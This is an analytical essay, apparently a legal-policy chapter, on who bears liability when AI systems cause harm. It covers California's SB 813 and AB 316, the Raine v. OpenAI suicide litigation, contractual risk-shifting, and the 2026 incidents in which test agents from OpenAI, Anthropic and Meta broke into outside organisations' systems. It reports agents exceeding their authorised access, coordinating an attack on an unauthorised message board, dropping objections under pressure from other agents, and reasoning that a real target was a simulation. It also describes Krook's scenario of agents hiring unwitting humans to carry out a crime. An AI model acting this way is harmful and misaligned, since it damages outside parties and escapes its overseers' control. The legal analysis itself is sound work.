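SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, began as a plan to give developers a defence. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system then injured someone or damaged property, its certification would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the claimant proves everything else. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

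Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually take opposite sides in liability disputes, both opposed the bill.

The defence grew weaker as the bill progressed. By June 2025 certification would only have created a rebuttable presumption against liability, which a claimant could overcome with evidence. By July 2026 the bill no longer included the defence and provided for voluntary standards. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives an audited developer no defence. If a claimant alleges that an AI system caused harm, an audit under one of the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

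The act lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but it does not certify developers. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, hiring an auditor is voluntary and the law takes effect on 1 January. Failing to meet a standard does not create liability on its own. The state has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors should apply, so courts may see few of these audits before then.

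Under the act, the fact that an audit took place is relevant whatever the audit found, so a report listing faults that the developer never fixed could help the claimant. Even a good report has limits, because the audited company may pay its auditor, although the fee cannot depend on the result. The audits cover the internal controls needed to comply with state law, and a developer could pass one without anybody checking whether its agent deletes the wrong accounts.

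An Illinois bill, SB 315, would produce more useful evidence. The California Assembly committee reports that the Illinois legislature passed it in 2026. The bill would require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and the auditor would have to describe and explain any material departure from the law's requirements. The state's attorney general would see the full report, and the public would see only a summary.

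### "The user got round them"

With this reply, the company accepts that its safeguards did not stop the harm but blames the person who used the system. The reply is convincing when that person is a thief with a stolen password, and the UK taskforce accepts that a developer or deployer is rarely liable for such misuse. It is much less convincing when the user is the victim and did something the company had expected users to do.

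The leading test case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT offered to help him write a suicide note (Carrier Management, 2025). IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports their claim that his death resulted from "deliberate design choices" OpenAI made when it released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue under product liability law that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

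In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about risk factors for self-harm dating back several years before he first used it. OpenAI also listed possible causes that included "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI said in the filing that users must follow its policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

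The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". This reply denies any misuse. The family can also argue that if there was misuse, OpenAI foresaw it, and this argument looks strong. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had a written policy against this use, which shows that it had anticipated the possibility.

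The policy is also a poor safeguard. Like a system prompt, it is advisory, and it depends on a user who may be in no state to follow it. California law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, so OpenAI may be unable to enforce its terms against a 16-year-old.

The 100 referrals are more substantial evidence of care. OpenAI had built a safeguard that, by its account, operated many times. But the referrals are also evidence that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations continued. A jury could reasonably ask whether the product should have done more by the fiftieth referral than it did at the first. The answer may depend on the full chat history, which OpenAI says supports its case.

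OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and it could win on that point even if the misuse defence fails. A jury that rejects misuse as a complete defence could still find Raine partly at fault and reduce the damages, although American courts generally judge a child's conduct against that of other children of the same age.

After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress. *Ault* may allow the family to use those changes in the product liability claim to show that a safer design was possible, but the family could not use them to prove negligence.

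The case has not reached trial. On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco ordered 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination means that one court handles the steps before trial, such as the exchange of evidence. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among the coordinated cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases and describes claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says that the court found common questions of law and fact, so a ruling on misuse in one case could affect the others. No court appears to have ruled on misuse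 yet.

OpenAI's terms of use will help it less against its newest opponents, state attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against the company on 14 October 2026. A state enforcing its own laws has not agreed to ChatGPT's terms, and it is not at fault when a teenager breaches them.

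### "The system acted on its own"

In California civil cases, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule is in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which was added by AB 316 and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The ban was mostly a precaution. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence, and the only attempt it cited was Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

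The ban is narrow because claimants must still prove their whole case. The original bill contained only the ban, and two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained. The final law lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

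If the record-deletion case came before a Californian court, the software firm's arguments would probably fare as follows:

| What the software firm argues | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to delete the account | Barred |
| Nobody could have foreseen a deletion of this kind | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| A better-tested agent would have deleted the account too | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
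| The storage company gave the agent a login that could delete records | Allowed, as evidence of another company's fault |
| The lettings agency kept no copies | Allowed, as an ordinary defence |

The first two arguments can rest on the same facts. An engineer might testify that the agent had never done anything similar in a million test runs. Under AB 316, the firm cannot use this testimony to blame the agent instead of itself, but it can use it to argue that a careful firm would not have expected the deletion. Most of the evidence for the barred argument remains usable in this way. The UK taskforce reaches a similar position through different reasoning, because it expects liability for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

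Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' agents contribute to one harm. The wording seems to remove it from all of them, since it covers every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI in question. The ban stops them all from blaming the machines, but each company can still say that another company's agent was at fault, which leaves a court to divide the loss between them. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could have the law presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility, unless the developer proves otherwise.

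AB 316 also does little where the claimant has to prove intent. Dickinson Wright points out that American laws against hacking generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to establish against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Such a company can deny intent without arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Gervais and Nay's proposal to treat some AI conduct as intentional would make the most difference in these cases. In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a federal bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that could make companies that build or run AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents.

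Outside court, companies and journalists still speak of AI systems as wrongdoers. In January 2026 news reports said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had "apologised" for producing sexualised images of children. Grok generated the text, which attributed the images to a failure in safeguards, because a user asked for an apology. A user who asked for a defence of the images might have got that instead. An apology normally commits a person to something, such as admitting fault or changing their behaviour, but this text committed nobody at xAI to anything. It was also not good evidence of what had gone wrong, for the same reasons that the PocketOS agent's "confession" was not.

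Company statements can do this more subtly. OpenAI attributed its agents' 2026 intrusions to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as Dickinson Wright quotes it. The description may be accurate, but it presents the models as the actors and leaves out the people who set the tasks and decided what the agents could reach. American law tends to take those people into account. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law on acting for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

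### "The customer agreed to bear the risk"

A supplier can also try to assign responsibility by contract before anything goes wrong. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Such a term may well be effective between the provider and the customer. If the storage company loses money because the model misread a request, the term could prevent it from recovering that money from the provider.

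A provider that also wants to pass on the cost of other people's claims would normally ask for an indemnity, which is the customer's promise to reimburse it. The customer may then pay for faults it could neither see nor correct. Reimbursement is reasonable when the problem came from a login the customer set up, but much less so when it came from something the provider saw in testing and didn't disclose.

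Neither term binds the lettings agency. A contract can take rights away only from those who agree to it, and the agency has no contract with the provider, so the storage company cannot give up the agency's right to sue. The agency must still establish a claim in tort, which may be hard when the loss is purely financial, but the provider's terms do not make it harder. If anything, they help a little, because a clause about the AI's mistakes is evidence that the provider expects some.

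An indemnity can still hurt an outsider indirectly. Suppose a blameless outsider loses $1 million, a court puts 60% of the fault on the provider and 40% on its customer, and each owes only its own share.

| Situation | Provider bears | Customer bears | Outsider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay, no indemnity | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Both can pay, with an indemnity | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
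| The customer has only $300,000, no indemnity | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| The customer has only $300,000, with an indemnity | $420,000 | $300,000 | $280,000 |

In the last row, the provider pays the outsider $600,000 and then claims that sum back from the customer, which also owes the outsider $400,000. If the customer's $300,000 is divided in proportion to its debts, the provider gets $180,000 and the outsider gets $120,000. The outsider never agreed to the indemnity but receives $180,000 less because of it. Either compulsory insurance for the customer or joint and several liability would prevent this.

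The law also limits what the parties can agree to. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code makes contracts unenforceable if they excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury. Such rules help large commercial customers less than consumers, because courts expect large customers to read what they sign. But a small storage company that accepts a provider's standard terms online may have had no real chance to negotiate them.

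### Who ends up with the loss

For the AI agent itself to answer for the deletion, it would have to pay for the loss, give an explanation that people could rely on, or suffer some consequence of its own. If the lettings agency loses $1 million and one of the four replies succeeds completely, the money comes from elsewhere:

| Reply | What it establishes | Who bears the $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| "We had safeguards" | Nobody was careless | The lettings agency, unless a contract or strict liability protects it |
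| "The user got round them" | The user is the wrongdoer | The user, or the agency if the user cannot pay |
| "The system acted on its own" | No person is liable, where the law allows this reply | The lettings agency |
| "The customer agreed to bear the risk" | The customer must absorb its supplier's share | The storage company |

Only the third reply treats the system as the wrongdoer, and it leaves the agency with nobody to collect damages from. Any explanation the agent generates still needs checking against the logs. The software firm might withdraw the agent, or the model developer might retrain the model, which would protect other customers. But those companies would decide whether to do so and would bear the cost, and the agency would still be without its files.

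## AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026

During 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with their task, without being asked to. In the record-deletion case, by contrast, an employee had asked for something close to what the agent did. The best-documented intrusions happened during tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The developer had built the model and decided to run the test, so it could not blame a careless customer. If it is hard to hold anyone legally responsible for these intrusions, it will be harder when the agent belongs to a customer.

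### What the companies disclosed

The largest intrusion happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI set up and ran the test itself, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

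| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a message board and reached the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage | Those leading the response, who did not know about the message board |
| About 8 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | The same people |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
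| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | Everyone |

The software developer Simon Willison adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

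OpenAI blamed misalignment, meaning that the models pursued something other than what their makers wanted, and in particular that they cheated on hard tasks. It also blamed its own conduct, saying that it had not run its usual monitoring on these tests and that staff had not passed on early warnings. This account is fairly candid, but outsiders have checked only part of it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew in May comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

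OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

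Anthropic says neither company knew this until the review. It began the review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day, and tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs the model during a test. Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The words "as if" let a company accept the work of fixing a problem without admitting liability for it.

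Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. It blamed its contractor Irregular, saying a misconfiguration had accidentally given the model internet access, The Indian Express reports. Another Irregular customer described a similar error quite differently. A court would not be bound by either description, and would ask who had agreed to seal off the test and whether the developer should have checked before starting a model it had told to hack.

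In September, OpenAI disclosed that its technology had also got into an Australian government system, which Dickinson Wright identifies as a website containing health information. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and said it was "working to do better in the future", according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express. Unlike the apology Grok generated, this one came from people who can change something. An Australian official said that liability in such cases must be traced to the intent of whoever created or directed the agent. Taken literally, this means nobody would be liable, because nobody intended the intrusion.

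### Why hacking law looks for intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is also hard to apply to AI agents. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. For a crime, the same legal person must commit the act and have the intent. At Hugging Face, the agents did the accessing, but the law does not recognise an agent as having a mind. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test and had no plan to enter another company's computers. According to law firms cited by The Indian Express, no court has considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

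OpenAI has said that its models had no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, quoted in Fortune (2026), agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A lack of malice may affect how we judge OpenAI, but it is a weak defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A student who breaks into a school's computer to find exam answers still accesses it intentionally, even with no wish to damage it.

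A prosecutor might look for evidence of intent in the text that the agents generated as they worked. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that in an email, it would be close to a confession. The passage is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession" because the model produced it during the attack. Under Gervais and Nay's proposal, a court could treat the agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to OpenAI.

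Treating the agents' reasoning as OpenAI's would work badly in criminal law, because the agents disagreed. Some declined to join the attack, and one dropped its objections after another agent posted "GO". A court would have to choose which agents' reasoning to attribute to the company.

Treating a model's reasoning as its developer's could produce arbitrary results, as Anthropic's three incidents show. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was probably real and carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation. In the third, a research model stopped when it worked out that the target was real. On this approach, Anthropic would have intended part of the first intrusion and made an honest mistake in the second, even though the same human error led to both. Developers would also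 have a reason to tell their models that every target is fictional, since a model that believes this cannot show an intention to attack a real one.

The alternative is to look at what the company's staff knew. One team at OpenAI knew in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission. That is evidence of recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. But the CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage still requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally, so recklessness about whether one's agents will break in is not enough.

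On 5 August 2026 a US appeals court gave its first prominent ruling on AI agents and the CFAA. Amazon had complained that agents made by Perplexity, an AI search company, covertly entered private Amazon customer accounts. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim, The Indian Express reports. The ruling seems to favour companies that make agents, but it has little bearing on Hugging Face, because Perplexity's agents were acting for human users who wanted the access, while none of Hugging Face's users had sent OpenAI's agents. The court was also predicting how Amazon's claim would fare, and such predictions can prove wrong once a court has heard all the evidence.

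### When the planner cannot be guilty

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that the gap in criminal law will grow as agents learn to hire people. Agents can already do this through online freelance platforms and RentAHuman, a site made for the purpose. Krook calls the people they hire "taskers". An agent could divide a crime into errands that are each lawful, so that none of the taskers knows they are contributing to a crime.

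Criminal law treats a person used like this as an "innocent agent", someone who carries out the act of a crime without a guilty mind. In an old English case that Krook discusses, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she innocently handed it to their child, who died. The wife was an innocent agent, and Saunders was guilty of murder. The law holds whoever planned the crime responsible, which works as long as the planner is a person.

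In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people to form the company and hold the meetings. Krook goes through the candidates:

- The user gave the instruction but did not intend a crime.
- The developer built the agent but did not intend a crime either.
- The agent planned the scheme but cannot have a guilty mind.
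- The taskers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of.

If they did not know, a crime has apparently taken place with no criminal. Krook also describes scenarios in which the user is anonymous, or in which a team of agents spreads the work among many taskers. The case is much simpler when a user bypasses a model's safeguards to commit a crime, because the intent is then the user's.

Even that user may escape liability if the agent goes on to commit a more serious crime. In England, foreseeing an accomplice's crime is only evidence of intending to help with it, because the UK Supreme Court rejected the *Chan Wing-siu* (1985) test in *R v Jogee* (2016). Krook relies on the older test to say that the user would be responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as a possibility, so the gap in liability is wider than Krook suggests.

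However, Krook is too quick to clear the user and the developer. Many crimes require only recklessness, and someone who gives an agent a credit card, tells it to make money and ignores it for weeks may well be reckless. The case for clearing a developer is also weaker if it has seen its agents break the law in testing. Krook's list works best for crimes that require intent, which include hacking under the CFAA's rule on access.

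Krook proposes making users and taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for harm to the public. The proposal for taskers is the hardest to accept, because someone paid to rent a room or deliver a parcel knows less about the plan than anyone else and could easily become a "liability sink" like the Uber safety driver. Krook also considers punishing the AI agent itself, but finds the idea impractical.

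### Negligence and the next intrusion

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that a company was careless about a foreseeable harm, not that anyone intended the intrusion, and the companies' own reports supply a good deal of the evidence. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand, and monitoring the tests as they ran, could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim may overstate how effective the monitoring would have been, because OpenAI improved it using what it had learned from the incident. The New York Times has also reported that OpenAI employees raised concerns about security during testing and that these were ignored.

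California's rule on later precautions would stop a claimant from using OpenAI's new controls to prove negligence. It probably would not exclude evidence of what staff saw in May.

The companies can reasonably defend turning off a model's usual safeguards for these tests, which are meant to find out what the model can do without them. A developer that never ran such tests would know less about the dangers of its product. OpenAI still seems open to criticism for leaving the safeguards off, because it found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But the developer's duty of care is mainly to contain the test, since, as Anthropic concedes, testing a model without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly sealed off.

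The companies' best defence was that they could not have foreseen the harm, and each disclosure weakens it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that negligence could be hard to establish if a model behaved harmfully in a way not seen before. He warned of "victims without perpetrators". When the first of Anthropic's incidents took place in April 2026, a developer could still say that few people had seen an agent attack outsiders during a test, though a similar case was already known. Krook cites an agent at Alibaba that, during its training, hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to.

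After 21 July, no large developer could say this. Anthropic's disclosure followed nine days later. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that two disclosures do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". A company that tests a hacking agent can now hardly argue that it needed no precautions, so it has to argue that the ones it took were reasonable.

The disclosures also give courts a rough incident rate to use in the Learned Hand formula, whereas before July they had none. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If it repeated those runs with the same setup, it should expect about three more. Suppose each incident costs its victims $100,000 and a thorough check of the internet connections costs $50,000. The expected loss is $300,000, so omitting the check would be careless if the check would prevent even a fifth of the incidents. Three incidents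 are too few to give a reliable rate, and the rate for another company's tests could be very different.

A claimant may still struggle to show the right kind of loss. Hugging Face's losses are probably the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, which makes them purely financial, like the lettings agency's. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said that he has no plans to sue. Customers whose data an agent exposed and shareholders who lost money could sue both the breached company and the developer. If the victim of Meta's model sued Meta, Meta could try to recover the money from Irregular.

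These are also the simplest cases the courts are likely to see. When a developer publishes a model's weights and a stranger modifies and runs the model, the developer can plausibly say that the stranger's choices led to the intrusion. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach comparable abilities soon.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

Hugging Face was unwilling to sue, so officials and campaigners took the lead. Four actions began or became public over four days in late September and early October 2026, according to the New York Times article in The Indian Express.

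On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. Florida has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Because the order is meant to prevent future harm, Florida does not have to calculate damages from past intrusions or show that anyone intended them. But the order would be hard for a state court to administer, because the court would have to decide who is fit to approve the safeguards and then supervise research that mostly happens outside the state.

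On 29 September a Californian nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The suit relies on California's computer crime law and its unfair competition law. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from defending itself by blaming the agents, but LASST still has to apply a computer crime law written for people who know what they are doing. LASST also faces a problem under the unfair competition law, because a private claimant must have lost money or property and the agents did not break into LASST's computers.

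Dickinson Wright reported on 9 November that OpenAI was contesting the suit. OpenAI pointed to the technical report it had published, its decision to slow development, and a model it had held back for not meeting its safety standards. All of this happened after the intrusion, so it does not show that OpenAI was careful in July, though it may persuade a judge that no order is needed to prevent another intrusion.

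The Federal Trade Commission's investigation into AI companies' potential liability for harm to consumers became public on 30 September. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to hack anyone. Carelessly running dangerous tests might count as an unfair practice.

California's attorney general said on 1 October that his office had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. This may be the most useful of the four, because a subpoena can require a company to hand over documents, and the most important disputed facts concern what OpenAI's staff knew before 7 July, the starting point of METR's investigation.

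### What the AI Agent Accountability Act would change

The bill that Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October tries to remove the obstacle in the CFAA. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for the operators of agents and for their developers. An operator would come under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop either of them. (Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act is a different bill.)

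This would move the mental element to an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is held responsible for a crash because they decided to drive after drinking. A prosecutor would no longer need to show that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, only that OpenAI released or ran an agent in the wrong way.

| Legal route | What someone has to prove about OpenAI | How strong the case looks |
|---|---|---|
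| CFAA as it stands | It intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers without authorisation | Weak |
| The bill's rule for operators | It knowingly ran the agents, and there was recklessness | Fairly strong, depending on whose recklessness counts |
| The bill's rule for developers | It had reason to know the agents could hack, and its safeguards were not reasonable | Strong |
| Negligence | It was careless about a foreseeable harm | Strong on carelessness, weaker on the kind of loss |

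The rule for developers fits these cases closely. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, so it could not deny that it had reason to know they might be able to. The dispute would be about the safeguards. The bill could not be used to punish OpenAI for what happened in July 2026, because the US Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws. It would also not help the lettings agency. The storage company had given its agent a login that allowed deletion, so wiping the files was probably not hacking.

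The rule for operators has an ambiguity that could undo it. As MeriTalk summarises it, the agent must act recklessly. If a court read it that way, the old problem of intent would return, because an agent that cannot intend anything in law cannot knowingly take a risk either. Hawley describes the rule more clearly in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He says that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", which means the user must be reckless.

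Murphy says that the heads of AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time". This part of the bill is open to a serious objection, because prison is a severe penalty for having "reason to know" of a danger and failing to take reasonable precautions, which is close to ordinary negligence. American law has some precedent for convicting executives who did not take part in the wrong. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse, but the fine was $250. Imprisoning an executive on the same basis would risk making them a scapegoat to fill the retribution gap.

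It is also unclear what would count as reasonable safeguards. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents work so fast and do so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A jury would have to decide whether this monitoring was good enough, with very little industry practice to compare it with.

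Most of the political opposition has been to regulation in general. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new rules on AI, and at the hearing the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would impose some extra cost on careful developers, but the objection about competition is weaker than it seems because the bill would not limit how capable a model can be. OpenAI's lack of safeguards also slowed its own work, as it paused some training for weeks afterwards. Even David Sacks, a White House adviser, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, have endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable when their systems go rogue.

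Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing tort law and the FTC's powers could already cover these cases, and that the need to prove intent limits what criminal law can do. He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable, and OpenAI would have a reason to take any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, even if a jury would not have required it. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A victim trying to recover its costs could benefit more from such a bill than from a prosecution.

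## How people divide blame between an AI system and the humans around it

When a case about AI harm reaches an American jury, the jurors often have to put a percentage on each party's fault. Some of them may think the AI system itself is partly to blame, but it cannot be a party, so the verdict form has no line for it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes instead. (This is a different team from the one behind *No One to Blame*.)

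### Mock jurors who blamed the machine

The researchers recruited 199 people in the US, all with at least a bachelor's degree, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After learning a simplified version of the test for negligence, each person judged two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had built and deployed the AI system, and the system itself.

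| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools and posted the recordings, and a scammer used one to trick her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the plan's warning to see a doctor | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers | 39.6% |
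| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from their shared server | 37.1% |

Of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once, mostly in the two cases where it had clearly contributed to the harm. Among the answers that Nguyen and colleagues quote, the AI's share of the fault ranges from 2% to 65%, and two people gave it 100%.

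The reasons varied too. Some participants thought the system had failed to take reasonable care, as a person might. The participant who gave it 65% of the blame in the data-loss case said that it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company because the company was not directly involved. This reasoning is very close to the reply "the system acted on its own", though nobody had made that argument to this participant. Another participant gave the system 35% in the same case but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to, which sounds more like a reason to blame the company.

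People who blamed the AI more were not much more likely to think that AI systems have minds. The AI's share of fault correlated only weakly with how much participants thought the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel pain and pleasure (0.11), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Two-thirds of participants rated these systems at zero for both pain and pleasure. Many people therefore seem willing to blame something that they don't think can suffer, although Sparrow argues that a machine that can't suffer can't be punished, and so can't be held responsible.

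### Where the machine's share went

The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three participants who had given identical answers in the leaked-manuscript case went in different directions:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
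| One kept the others in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved it to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The last participant assigned the company less fault than before, although its conduct had not changed. If damages are reduced in proportion to the victim's fault, this author can recover at most $75,000 of the $100,000 loss, compared with $90,000 if the company had taken on the AI's share.

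Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. The first assumes that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault. By that measure, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). The second assumes that the company, user and victim should keep the same proportions of blame relative to one another. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

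The 73% figure depends on treating the AI like an employee, whose faults the employer answers for, or like a product under strict liability. Someone who thinks the system acted independently could reasonably reject both comparisons. The 27% figure is better evidence of a bias because it counts only people who moved more blame to the victim or user than keeping the proportions required. But even 27% may be too high, because people change their minds when they answer a question twice, and no comparison group divided the fault again with the AI still on the list.

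The data-loss case resembles the record-deletion case, and its result is a bad sign for the lettings agency. With the AI removed, participants put an average of 41% of the fault on the man who lost his data. However, he had set up and managed the shared server and had ignored two emails recommending free backups. The agency also kept no copies, but it did not run the database or give anyone the login, so a jury would probably blame it less.

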